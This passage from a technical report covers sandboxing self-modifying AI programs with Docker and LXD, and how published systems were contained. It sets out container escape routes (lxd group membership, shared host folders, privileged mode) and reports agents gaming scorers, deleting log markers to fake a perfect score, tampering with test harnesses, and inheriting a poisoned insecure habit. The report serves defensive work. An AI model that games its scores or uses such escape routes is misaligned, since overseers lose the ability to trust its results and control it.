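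| Deletion of every file | The read-only root file system, for files from the image | Any of these settings, for files in the output folder |

In a container limited to two CPUs, an endless loop can use up to 1,200 seconds of processor time in ten minutes, an eighth of a 16-core host's capacity. Docker has no option to limit how long a container runs. It can limit each process's processor time, but a waiting process uses almost none, and every new process starts its own count. With a limit of 600 seconds per process, 256 busy processes sharing the two CPUs could run for more than 21 hours.

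The controller therefore has to keep the time and tell the daemon to stop the container. The daemon first sends a request to exit, which a program running as process 1 ignores unless it has code to handle it. If the program is still running after 10 seconds, the default wait, the daemon forces it to stop. The controller can also skip the request and kill the container at once. When process 1 dies, the kernel kills every other process in the container. If the controller crashes before it stops the container, the generation keeps running. A second timer on the host, which kills any container older than ten minutes, would then stop it.

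If every process keeps copying itself, one process becomes 256 after eight doublings and, without a limit, could pass a million after twenty. Here the kernel blocks the 257th, but the first 256 keep competing for the two CPUs until the timeout. Linux also has an older limit that counts all of an account's processes, even across containers, so the operator has to choose the right setting. In Docker's example, that limit is set to three and four containers under the same account need one process each, so the fourth fails to start.

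If the operator sets only the 4 GB memory limit, Docker lets the container use another 4 GB of swap if the host has it, and the generation may run very slowly instead of failing. Setting the combined limit for memory and swap to 4 GB as well prevents this. When the generation reaches the limit, the kernel kills one of its processes, but not always the main one, so a faulty program may keep starting replacements that fail in the same way until the timeout. The limit also doesn't reserve memory for the container, so ten such generations could together try to use 40 GB on a host with 32 GB, and the host would run out of memory even though none of them had exceeded its limit.

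Preventing a full disk takes the most preparation. The read-only root file system stops the generation from filling the writable layer, and writes to the scratch directory fail once it holds 1 GB. The scratch directory is in memory, so its contents count toward the 4 GB memory limit. But the output folder is on the host's disk, and none of the limits described so far applies to it. The operator could put it on its own small partition or set a quota in the host's file system.

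Logs can also fill the disk, because Docker normally saves a program's printed output in a log file on the host, outside the container's file system. A loop that prints 50 MB of text per second would produce a 30 GB log in ten minutes, even though the generation cannot write to any file from its image. To prevent this, the operator has to limit the size of the logs, for example by having Docker discard the oldest entries.

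If the generation needed a writable root file system, limiting its size would be harder. Docker has an option for this, but only some storage systems support it. With overlay2, the host's disk must also use XFS with quotas turned on. New installations since version 29 use the containerd image store instead, and its default storage component is not listed as supporting the option. An operator should therefore test the limit by trying to exceed it. Even a program that writes no new data can use a lot of space, because changing a file's permissions can copy the whole file into the writable layer. Doing this to every file in a 10 GB image could use up to another 10 GB for each container.

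Deleting every file in a container leaves the image intact. If the root file system is read-only, the deletion fails. If it is writable, the files disappear from that container, but the next container started from the image has them again. The output folder is not protected in this way, because the generation must be able to write there. It can therefore delete anything in the folder, and those files are then gone from the host. The controller can limit the loss by giving each generation a new, empty folder and mounting the code of earlier generations as read-only, or not at all.

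## How does LXD differ from Docker?

LXD uses the same kernel features as Docker, but it starts a whole Linux system in each container. In a Docker container, process 1 is usually the application, such as one generation of a self-modifying program. In an LXD container, process 1 is a service manager, normally systemd, which starts background services, runs scheduled jobs and restarts programs that fail.

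A generation can therefore change much more than its own source code. It can install a database, add a job that runs every night, or register itself as a service that starts whenever the container does. It is also harder to stop, because it is not process 1. If the controller kills a generation in an LXD container, the service manager keeps running, and so may any background process that the generation started. To be sure of ending those processes too, the controller has to stop the whole container.

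According to Ubuntu's *LXD vs Docker*, LXD's system containers usually last a long time and may hold several applications, while people create, delete and replace Docker containers as needed. This difference is more custom than mechanism, since an operator can keep a stopped Docker container for months or delete an LXD container after ten seconds.

### What root inside the container is on the host

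The main security difference is what the container's root account amounts to on the host. LXD normally gives a container a range of the host's account numbers and adds a fixed offset to every number used inside:

$$h = b + c, \qquad 0 \le c < n,$$

where $c$ is an account's number inside the container, $h$ is its number on the host, $b$ is the start of the range and $n$ is its length. In the most common setup, according to Ubuntu's *Idmaps for user namespace*, $b$ is 1,000,000 and $n$ is 1,000,000,000. Root inside the container, account 0, is then account 1,000,000 on the host, and an ordinary account numbered 1000 is account 1,001,000. Some hosts use other numbers. The example in Ubuntu's *LXD containers and virtual machines* starts at 100,000 and covers 65,536 accounts.

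Inside the container, root can install software, manage accounts and change any of the container's own files. The kernel limits these powers to things owned by accounts in the range of host accounts assigned to the container. The host's real root is outside that range, so the container's root has no more right to change a file owned by the host's root than any unprivileged account on the host does.

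If a generation running as root escapes but is still account 1,000,000 on the host, it can't read the operator's private files, stop the controller or load code into the kernel. It can read any host file open to every account, which may include a carelessly stored access key, and write to the host's shared temporary folders. It may be able to reach services that accept connections only from the host. It can also look for a second flaw that would make it root on the host.

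The mapping doesn't help if an escape gives the program control of the kernel, because the kernel enforces the mapping. Linux Containers, the project that maintains LXC, argues that most escapes from an unprivileged container are general kernel bugs, because they would work just as well for any ordinary user on the host. That is a reasonable way to decide who should fix them, but the operator of a self-modifying program is exposed to these bugs whoever is responsible for the fix.

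By default, all of LXD's unprivileged containers share one range of host user IDs, so root in each of them is the same host account. A generation that escaped from one container could have an owner's rights over files in the others. Even without an escape, containers that share a range can use up each other's per-account limits. LXD has an option that gives each container its own range, usually of 65,536 IDs, which makes sense for generations that should not affect one another. A billion IDs is enough for about 15,000 such ranges.

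### Defaults in LXD and Docker

LXD containers are unprivileged by default, as Canonical's *Security* states, which means that root in the container maps to an unprivileged user on the host. Incus has the same default. Docker's documentation describes this mapping as "available but not enabled by default". An operator can enable it in Docker in two ways.

Docker supports user-namespace remapping. In the example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, root inside the container becomes account 231,072 on the host, which has no privileges there. The operator turns remapping on for the whole daemon, and all its containers then use the same range of host account IDs unless the operator exempts one. Docker recommends doing this on a new installation because existing images and containers are hidden once remapping starts. Remapped containers cannot share the host's network, and the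 operator must set the ownership of any shared folder in advance. The daemon still runs as root.

Docker's *Rootless mode* describes another option, which is to run both the daemon and its containers without root. This makes a flaw in the daemon much less serious. But root inside a rootless container normally maps to the account that started the daemon, so an escaped generation could read that person's files and keys. Running the daemon from an account that holds nothing else is safer.

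In rootless mode, a container can also run without its configured limits. According to Docker's *Tips*, Docker ignores the limits on processor time, memory and number of processes unless the host uses both systemd and the newer version of control groups. On a host with both, the memory and process limits usually work without further setup, but the processor limit needs a change to systemd's configuration. An operator who switches to rootless mode should test all three limits again.

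The Linux Containers project calls a container privileged if root inside it is also root on the host. By that definition, an ordinary Docker container is privileged, although Docker uses the word more narrowly. The project considers privileged containers in its sense unsafe for untrusted code running as root, because only capabilities, seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux, and namespaces protect the host. In an unprivileged container, it regards most of these as extra protection.

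Docker's default seccomp filter, however, is stricter than LXD's. It permits only listed system calls, while LXD's blocks a few dangerous actions, such as loading code into the kernel, because a full Linux system needs many different calls. Code in a default LXD container can therefore reach more of the kernel than code in a default Docker container, but it has fewer rights on the host if it escapes. An operator can avoid much of this risk in Docker by running the program under an ordinary account, which Docker considers the best protection against code that tries to gain more privileges.

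### Snapshots as saved generations

LXD can save a container's disk as a snapshot and later restore the container to it. For a self-modifying program, a snapshot can preserve a generation's source code, installed software and settings. Ubuntu's *How to back up instances* explains that LXD keeps snapshots forever by default and that only their expiry date can be edited. Code inside the container can't delete them, because the LXD daemon manages them from outside.

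Suppose generation 12 scores well. The controller takes a snapshot, creates a new container from it, and lets the program rewrite itself there as generation 13. If generation 13 fails, the controller deletes the new container, and generation 12 is untouched. The controller can use generation 12 as a parent again by making another copy from the snapshot, so the snapshots serve as the loop's archive of possible parents. LXD can also take snapshots on a schedule, up to once a minute, but a scheduled snapshot might capture a file that the program is halfway through rewriting, so it is better for the controller to stop the container before taking a snapshot.

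Many of LXD's storage systems save only what has changed when they take a snapshot. If the full system takes up 2 GB and each generation changes 50 MB, a thousand snapshots need about 50 GB on top of the original, whereas a thousand full copies would need 2 TB. LXD's simplest storage option, which keeps containers in ordinary directories, is much less efficient.

A snapshot normally covers only the container's main disk. It leaves out folders shared from the host, and it leaves out attached storage volumes unless the operator includes them. LXD does not fully support saving a container's running state, so a snapshot doesn't reliably capture running programs, and a restored generation starts again from its files. LXD stores snapshots in the same storage pool as the container, so one disk failure can destroy the program and all its saved generations. Exporting important generations to another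 disk protects them from such a failure.

Docker can save a stopped container's changes as a new image, which is similar to taking an LXD snapshot. LXD's advantage is mostly convenience, since it has built-in commands for restoring, copying and scheduling snapshots of a whole system.

### Changes that accumulate

The drawback of keeping the same system running is that each generation inherits the changes earlier ones made. Generation 5 might upgrade a library, generation 8 might change a setting without restoring it, and generation 20 might score well only because of both. Its source code would then fail on a clean machine, and its score would partly measure the state of the container. Restarting the container doesn't undo the changes, because they are stored on disk.

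Harmful changes also persist in LXD. If generation 40 adds a faulty nightly job and nobody notices until generation 60, every snapshot in that line since generation 40 contains the job. The controller can go back to generation 39 and lose 21 generations of work, or somebody can search a whole Linux system for the fault. In Docker's usual workflow, the job would have disappeared with generation 40's container unless the controller had copied it into the next one.

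A controller can limit the problem by copying only the source code out of each generation and testing it in a fresh container. This makes the score fairer but removes much of the reason for choosing LXD.

### Settings that weaken an LXD container

Privileged mode removes the user ID mapping, so root inside the container is root on the host. Canonical warns that root in such a container will be able to find ways to escape. The Linux Containers project knows of several, and says it can't block some of them without making ordinary containers unusable. Privileged mode is therefore unsuitable for self-modifying programs, especially since the project usually doesn't treat newly discovered escapes as security flaws that need a quick fix.

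LXD's nesting setting lets a container run other containers inside it. A self-modifying program might need this if it starts a Docker container for each test. The setting is off by default because it gives the code access to more kernel features. Canonical's *How to harden security for LXD* warns that combining nesting with privileged mode gives root access to the host. It is usually safer for the controller to start the test containers from outside.

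Shared host folders are a more common weakness. With the usual mapping, root inside the container can't write to a folder that belongs to the operator unless everyone can write to it. To get around this, LXD lets the operator map an account inside the container directly to an account on the host, for example to share a home directory. Code running under that account can then change the shared files with the operator's permissions, and restoring a snapshot won't undo the changes. If the code escapes, it also has the operator's permissions elsewhere on the host. Canonical recommends making shared disks read-only where possible.

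Some agent developers already treat shared folders as an exception to the container's protection. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Nous Research's agent Hermes skips its check for dangerous commands when it works in a container, unless the container has a host folder attached.

LXD's network defaults are also fairly open. Containers normally share a virtual network, where one container can spoof another's address. LXD has filters that prevent this, but the operator has to turn them on. A generation of the program that doesn't need network access should run without a network interface.

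### Who controls the daemon

The LXD daemon runs as root, and any member of the host's lxd group can control it. Members can attach any of the host's files or devices to a container and loosen any container's security settings, so membership gives them the equivalent of root access to the host. Canonical warns of this and advises giving membership only to people who could be trusted with root access.

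STAR Labs' *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (2026) reports that all five long-term Ubuntu Server releases from 18.04 to 26.04 put the first user account in the `lxd` group. On the four releases from 20.04 onward, STAR Labs got from that account to root without entering a password. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu no longer comes with LXD, but members of the group can install it without a password. Ubuntu's security team replied that the first user is meant to be equivalent to root and that it would not change the default. STAR Labs also found that starting LXD turns off a restriction across the whole host that Ubuntu uses to make some kernel flaws harder to reach.

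The first user can normally become root anyway, but has to enter a password. A program running under that account doesn't know the password, so membership in the `lxd` group gives it root access it would otherwise lack. A generation inside an unprivileged container does not get this access, since its account on the host is not in the group. But an agent tested directly on the host before the container is set up may in effect have root from the start. The same is true of the controller, which needs the daemon to create containers. A generation that can edit the controller's code can therefore take over the host without technically escaping its container.

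LXD can also give users access to only certain projects. In 2026, contributors to LXD and Incus found several ways around this restriction, some of which let a user run commands on the host as root. Other flaws let malicious container images read or write the host's files. According to Ubuntu's *Critical vulnerabilities found*, LXD versions 6.9, 5.21.5, 5.0.7 and 4.0.11 fix these flaws.

Access to Docker's ordinary daemon also amounts to root, but somebody normally has to add an account to Docker's group on purpose.

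### LXD in use

Researchers at Auburn University have used LXD for work that resembles a self-modification loop, except that people write the changes. They put known backdoors into software to test whether analysis tools detect them, which means editing, rebuilding, running and resetting a program dozens of times. Their paper *Building a testbed for backdoored programs with LXD* explains that virtual machines took too long to start, while an LXD container started in seconds and still behaved like a full system. The researchers delete the container after each run.

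*Sandboxing Agent Code*, a page from an online course, also treats the container as disposable. It suggests Docker or the similar Podman for ordinary short tasks, and Incus or LXD for tasks that need a fuller Linux system. Its Incus example allows one processor, 1 GB of memory, 128 processes and 30 seconds, with no network. The controller copies the script in, copies one output folder out and deletes the container. For hostile code, the course recommends a virtual machine or a separate computer.

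LXD sets no limits on processor time, memory or processes by default. *LXD Sandboxing* (2026), a shorter page from the same course, lists protection against endless loops as a reason to use LXD, but that protection depends on settings like those in the longer example.

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has an experimental LXD option for tools that don't work in standard Docker containers. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the user has to create and start the container first, and the agent then works in a project folder shared from the host. The container can therefore persist between sessions, and the agent's edits directly change the project files on the host.

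None of these is a published self-modifying system. Those mostly use Docker.

### Docker and LXD compared

The table compares Docker's ordinary daemon with LXD, both with their default settings unless it says otherwise.

| | Docker | LXD |
|---|---|---|
| Usual contents | One application | A full Linux system with a service manager |
| Root inside the container | Root on the host, with reduced powers | A powerless account, such as 1,000,000 |
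| Separate account range for each container | No; with remapping on, containers share one range | Optional |
| System-call filter | Permits a list of calls and blocks the rest | Blocks a short list of dangerous actions |
| Processor, memory and process limits | None | None |
| Usual way to undo a change | Start a new container from the image | Restore a snapshot |
| Control of the daemon | Amounts to root | Amounts to root |
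| Virtual machines | Not built in | Built in |

LXD and Incus can start a virtual machine with almost the same commands as a container, which makes it easier to move a program to stronger isolation later. In a container from either tool, however, the code uses the host's kernel, and the configuration matters more than the choice of tool. If a generation has to run as root, LXD's defaults are safer. But a Docker container with an ordinary account, no capabilities and no network is a better choice than an LXD container that shares the operator's home directory. Docker is also simpler for a program that only rewrites its own Python files, because each generation starts from a clean image. LXD makes more sense when the generations have to install and manage services and someone is willing to track what they leave behind.

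## How have self-modifying systems been contained in practice?

Published self-modifying systems differ in which parts run inside the container. In *DARWIN* (Jiang, 2026), a language model rewrites the code that trains a group of smaller language models. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), a coding agent works on its own codebase. The table compares these two systems with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine. In all four, the language model that writes the changes stays unchanged.

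| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine | DARWIN | Self-Improving Coding Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The agent's Python code | Prompts, tools, memory and the meta agent's procedure | Training code | The agent's whole codebase, including its oversight |
| What stays fixed | Parent selection and the archive | Scorers, archive, budget and acceptance rules | Control script and evaluation scripts | The program that runs the loop |
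| Where new code runs | A temporary Docker container for each agent | A fresh Docker container or cloud sandbox for each run | A Docker set-up shared by all agents | A Docker container |
| Network | "Limited" | Off by default | Not specified | Access to model providers, and optionally to web pages |
| Controller | On the host | Outside the sandbox | In the same set-up as the agents | Outside the agent's folder |
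| Who approves a change | Automatic test | Automatic tests, plus a human for large gains | Automatic test, plus a human for special requests | Automatic test |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the controller picks a parent agent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in its own code, producing a new agent.

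The scorer uses SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects for an agent to fix. Testing every generation on the whole set would cost too much, so each starts with ten tasks. A generation that can still edit code gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two, the scorer tests it on 200 in all. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run of about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

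The changes were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later ones could view selected lines and replace specific text. Some versions also tried a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. When the researchers switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 59.5% and the original agent scored 19.0%, so the gains did not depend on one particular model.

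Much of the improvement depended on keeping old versions. When Zhang and colleagues always built on the latest working version, the score reached only 23.0%. It reached 39.7% when they always chose the best-scoring version as the parent, and 39.0% when the original agent wrote every change. The containers also ran a lot of broken code, since only 51.3% of the generations in the main run could still edit a codebase.

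Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in sandboxes with strict limits on time and resources. The agents had "limited network access" and could not modify the host or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The archive recorded every change, so the researchers could trace a fault back through earlier generations. They did not use any of the finished agents on real projects.

In the README of the project's code repository, Zhang and colleagues require Docker and tell the user to start the controller directly on the host. If Docker denies permission, they tell the user to join the host's Docker group, which amounts to getting root. The keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models go into the same account's start-up file, so a generation that managed to change the controller would gain the keys too. Jiang writes that the system keeps the generations away from the controller by creating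 a temporary container for each agent, retrieving the results and destroying the container.

The README gives no settings for the containers' network or memory, so a reader can't tell from it what "limited" means. It is also unclear whether the agent can edit its scorer. The paper's ethics statement restricts self-modification to "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". An evaluation harness is the code that runs the tests, so an agent that could edit it might change its own score. Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues describe only the agent's code as editable, so the ethics statement may just be loosely worded.

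They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the generated agents. That is reassuring about this run, but the run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. A stronger model could find weaknesses in the same set-up that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed.

### Keeping the controller and scorer out of reach

Ganesan protects the fixed part of the Infinity Machine mainly by leaving its files out of the sandbox. Each run uses a fresh Docker container, or a sandbox from the cloud company Modal, with a read-only root file system. The sandbox contains the editable files, the public part of the task and the parent solution. The controller's code, the hidden test data, the official scorer and all credentials stay outside.

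When the run ends, the controller scores the solution in a separate sandbox, so background processes the agent left behind or test programs it altered in its own container cannot affect the official score. The controller also keeps its own record of the commands the agent ran, so it does not have to rely on the agent's account.

Agents often get a local copy of a checking program so they can test their work. For many of the mathematical tasks, the official scorer is the same program run again elsewhere. This separation prevents tampering but doesn't hide the scorer's weaknesses from the agents. Hidden test data helps only with tasks that have it, such as a routing problem with unseen maps.

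The controller runs another check on edits to the Infinity Machine itself before any testing. It rejects an edit that changes more than 12 files or anything outside the editable part, and it compares the protected files byte for byte with the originals.

DARWIN has much weaker separation. Its Docker setup contains the control script and all the agents, each in its own folder. The language model's prompt includes an instruction not to provide root access to the control script's directory, and Jiang checks by hand for potentially damaging behavior. The system also leaves the evaluation scripts out of the rewriting step, though Jiang writes that this check could be more robust.

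A prompt is a poor way to protect the control script. Models sometimes disregard prompts, and even a model that follows its instructions could write training code with a wrong file path that overwrites the control script when it runs. If everything runs as root, which is Docker's default, ordinary file permissions would not prevent this. Jiang recommends running the whole system on a virtual machine as well. This would help protect the physical computer, but the control script would still be inside the virtual machine with the agents.

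DARWIN did little to test these arrangements. Its experiment lasted five generations and about 19 minutes, and 18 of 48 training runs failed with errors. The best model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by about 2%, which Jiang does not consider a significant improvement. The abstract also reports a 1.26% improvement in how fully training used the hardware, but the figures in the paper show a small decline. Jiang thinks temporary containers like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would be slow for large models but may be necessary.

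DARWIN's way of handling requests for new resources is worth copying. When a model needs another dataset, software library or script, it writes a request to a file, and a human decides whether to grant it. The model can then get new resources without general internet access.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent keeps the program that runs the loop outside the agent's folder. According to its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, users should always run the agent in the supplied Docker container. But the agent can edit everything in its own folder, including an "overseer". This second language model checks every 30 seconds by default whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and it can message the agent or cancel its work. A later generation could weaken the overseer, perhaps by making it run less often to save money. The benchmark code is in the same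 folder, so the scores are trustworthy only if the loop uses its own clean copy.

The agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to as much as 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Each task had a 300-second timeout and a $10 cost cap, and half of the measure used to choose the next parent rewarded low cost and speed. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster and cheaper file editing. Part of the rise therefore came from fitting the work into five minutes, and the same agents might have improved less under a looser limit.

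HyperAgents, a 2026 system from some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers, shows how a shared folder can undo the separation. According to its hosted documentation, every generation runs in a fresh container, which is supposed to prevent generated code from affecting the host. But the container can write to the host's copy of the project repository, which includes the controller's code. The controller restores the repository to its original state after each generation. This undoes accidental edits, but it runs inside the container that the generation has just used, so it is weak protection against code that deliberately tries to preserve a change. Mounting the repository read-only and copying out only the proposed changes would be safer.

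### Who approves a change

In most of these systems, no human approves a new generation before it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps any working version, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent uses the version with the best result so far for the next round. Both would accept a harmful change that did not affect the test results.

*Ouroboros* (2026) lets the owner decide how much the agent may change. In "light" mode, the agent cannot edit its own repository. "Advanced" mode allows ordinary edits but protects the parts that govern the agent, and "pro" mode allows changes to those parts after a review. The launcher and supervisor are separate from the editable repository.

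*The Prime and the Lab* (lispmeister, 2026) proposed a design for Loom, a hobby project, that runs the live agent and its modified copy in separate containers, each with its own lightweight virtual machine. A supervisor on the host creates and destroys the containers. The live agent sends test inputs to the copy and decides whether the copy should replace it. The live agent can also rewrite its own method of testing, so one bad change could cause it to accept every later one. lispmeister acknowledges this risk and relies at first on logs and human review.

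Five days later, after 16 failed attempts, Loom accepted its first change without human involvement. The agent made two private functions public and wrote tests for them, which took 56 seconds. According to *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026), a second agent outside the first one's container then fetched the change, ran 236 tests and asked a language model for a review. Running the tests meant running the new code, so the code ran outside the first agent's container before the review approved it. Unless the second agent had its own container, a destructive bug could have reached the host. lispmeister has not tested whether a deliberately misleading change would get past the reviewer.

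### The relay for model calls

An ordinary coding agent would not work in a container without a network, because it calls a language model on a provider's servers at almost every step. It also needs an API key, which the provider uses to charge the operator for each call.

HyperAgents lets its container use the host's network so that the agent can reach the model. The agent can then also reach anything else the host can, including services that the host offers only to programs on the same machine. The Self-Improving Coding Agent passes the model providers' API keys into its container. Code there can read the keys, use them for calls that the controller doesn't know about, or accidentally save them in a log.

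In the Infinity Machine, the container for an ordinary run has no network or credentials, so model calls have to go through something outside it. The controller checks the run's spending before each call. This works well if the code that contacts the model stays fixed and only the commands the model issues run in the container. It is harder with a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent rewrites the code that uses the model. That code has to run inside the container to be isolated, so the container needs some connection to the model.

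A relay, a small program outside the container, can provide that connection. It is the only network destination the container can reach. The generation sends it a request without a real key. The relay checks that the requested model is permitted, adds the key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. It can also track the cost and stop forwarding requests once the generation has spent its budget. A generation that tried to give itself a larger budget, as one did in STOP, would not have the key it needed to do so.

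Docker sells a version of this arrangement for coding agents, called Docker Sandboxes, which intercepts requests to model providers and inserts the user's credentials. According to Docker's beginner's guide, the real keys stay on the user's machine while the agent runs in a microVM, and a network policy blocks other connections unless the user allows them. A researcher can build a simpler relay for a single provider.

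The Infinity Machine caps each run at $4 by default, so 80 generations could spend about $320, however they rewrote themselves. The total could be slightly higher because the cap is checked before each call, and a run's last call may exceed it. A separate budget for the whole experiment would prevent a faulty controller from starting hundreds of runs.

A relay still lets some information out, because a generation can put any file it can read into a prompt to the provider. The operator should therefore keep private data out of the container even if the relay is its only connection. The relay should also block provider features that the agent doesn't need. For example, some providers' models can search the web during a call, which would give a generation indirect internet access.

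Running an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware avoids sending prompts to an outside company. The container still needs a connection to the program that runs the model, but that program does not need the internet. The operator has to pay for the hardware, and the model is usually less capable.

### Safeguards that faced a real test

Ganesan added a per-run spending cap to the Infinity Machine after a single agent worked for 40 minutes, used 2.1 million input tokens and cost $7.15, pushing a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. Five of the 104 recorded runs in the main experiments later reached the cap. This is good evidence that the cap was needed and that it stopped runs, although no agent is known to have tried to evade it.

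Memory limits were harder to get right. Early on, the host ran short of memory and two agents' runs died before the controller could score them. In another case, a scorer's sandbox had a fixed 2 GB limit, and a valid evaluation failed because it needed more. Ganesan now sets the scorer's resources separately for each task.

The rule for accepting changes to the Infinity Machine itself has had only one real test. The system wrote four pieces of advice for its future runs, such as not to repeat searches that had already failed. With this advice, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other. But the cost rose to 2.02 times its previous level, above the limit of 1.5, so the controller rejected the change. Ganesan notes that the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

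All of the discoveries Ganesan reports therefore came from the system's original prompts and tools. The sandbox contained agents that wrote and ran a lot of new code, but it never had to contain an Infinity Machine that had successfully modified itself. The rule that holds back gains above 0.3 for human review never applied, because the only self-written change gained 0.017.

Agents sometimes also wrote the scorer, in a mode that ran without human help. In that mode, the controller tested the scorer on known cases, and another agent tried to create invalid solutions that the scorer would accept. In three runs, that agent produced between 18 and 24 files per run, and the final scorers rejected all of them. But in one run the scorer would have given a better solution a lower score, and none of the checks caught the error. The attacks did not test whether the scorer ranked valid solutions correctly.

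There is much less evidence about the sandboxes themselves. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape or to read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one. Zhang and colleagues' safety discussion lists sandboxing and time limits as precautions but describes no attempt to break them. The DARWIN paper reports no test of the system's prompt or manual checks, and Robeyns and colleagues do not measure how well their overseer catches bad behavior.

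An operator can test the basic settings before starting a long run by replacing the first generation with a harmless program that tries a few forbidden actions. It might try to connect to an outside test server, write to the read-only file system, open a dummy file in the scorer's directory and make one more model call than allowed. If any of these succeeds, the configuration is wrong. The test takes only a few minutes and would catch mistakes such as an open network or a writable copy of the controller, but it would not find an unknown flaw in the kernel.

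## What harm can the program do inside its container?

Even if a container blocks every file read and connection that the operator did not allow, a generation can still get a score it does not deserve. It can also pick up a fault and pass it on to every generation built from it. If the run goes well, somebody will take the best generation out of the container and use it, since that is usually the purpose of the run.

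### False scores

Zhang and colleagues found a false score in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind its agents, became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's answer as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. The experiment tested whether the system could evolve a scaffold that prevented these false records.

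Each generation of the agent attempted three programming tasks, and its logs were scored from 0 to 2. A 2 meant that the logs contained no invented tool use and that the agent had used a real tool every time it called the model. The scorer detected invented calls using markers that the agent's code put in the log. Over 150 iterations, the best agent that did not cheat the scorer reached 1.67, partly through changes that deleted invented results from the model's text. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the model was still inventing tool use.

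The score did not reveal this, but the recorded code change shows the deleted lines. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they did not. The agent could still game the score because the scorer relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. The Infinity Machine avoids this weakness because its controller keeps its own record of tool use.

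The Infinity Machine's scorers had other weaknesses. Ganesan describes four cases of gaming. In one, agents were looking for the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. They had got down to five parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but two and a half minutes into the next session they reported a network with only one. The scorer's counting rule was too loose, and a stricter count gave five again. In another case, agents searched telescope data for planets, and one submitted 279 doubtful sightings after noticing that the scorer would give credit for them. Two scorers remained exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them.

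The agents submitted these solutions in the ordinary way, without tampering with a scorer, and the scorer gave them too much credit. Of the 39 runs that beat the solution they started from, eight owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that Ganesan later corrected. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or final report before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Checking those notes takes little effort, but it works only as long as agents keep writing down the loopholes they find.

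According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a single program with a false high score can make the rest of the search meaningless because later generations inherit such tricks. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes its tests, and bars suspicious candidates from becoming parents. Checking the scorer in advance also helps somewhat. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, reports that an AI critic caught many common loopholes before a search began, but that gaming was still common once the search was running.

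*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) estimates how often self-modifying systems corrupt their own testing. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to check the published code changes of five systems for edits that undermined how a system runs, scores, selects or records its versions, or what it passes on to later ones. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of HyperAgents'. The lowest rate among the five systems was 18.3%.

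Nobody has confirmed the individual findings behind these figures, and the definition covers honest mistakes as well as gaming. The auditor, Luna, also makes errors. When Wang and colleagues planted pairs of bad and harmless edits in real code changes, Luna found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a code change contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each independently at that rate, it would flag at least one of them about 48% of the time. The true rates could therefore be well below the reported ones, or above them where Luna missed something.

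Selecting agents by score doesn't always make gaming worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured gaming on a kind of task not used in selection, writing fast code for graphics processors. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85. The rate for a human-designed agent was 39%. The experiment does not identify which changes caused the fall, and 32% is still far too high to trust the scores without checking them.

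### Faults that later generations inherit

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) that secretly added a back door to a login program. It also added the code for doing this to any new compiler it built, so recompiling the compiler from clean source code would not remove the back door.

Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* applies this idea to coding agents that write their own successors. The attacker in their study supplies only the benchmark, the set of tasks on which the agent tests itself, perhaps by publishing one that other people then use. The attacker cannot change the original agent or its model.

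The main benchmark had five small tasks that asked for code to fetch data over an encrypted web connection. Code could pass the tests only by skipping the check of the server's identity. Skipping the check can make sense with a private test server, but on the public internet it lets someone who controls part of the network impersonate a website.

The researchers let three systems improve themselves on these tasks for 4 to 12 generations. They then tested the evolved agents three times on each of ten new tasks, which involved ordinary public websites and gave no reason to skip the check. To see whether the fault would disappear, they also let one contaminated agent from each system keep improving itself for roughly four to ten more generations, on three different sets of tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure.

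| System and model | After the poisoned tasks | After more generations on clean tasks | After more generations on general security tasks | After more generations on tasks that penalize this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine with an altered prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
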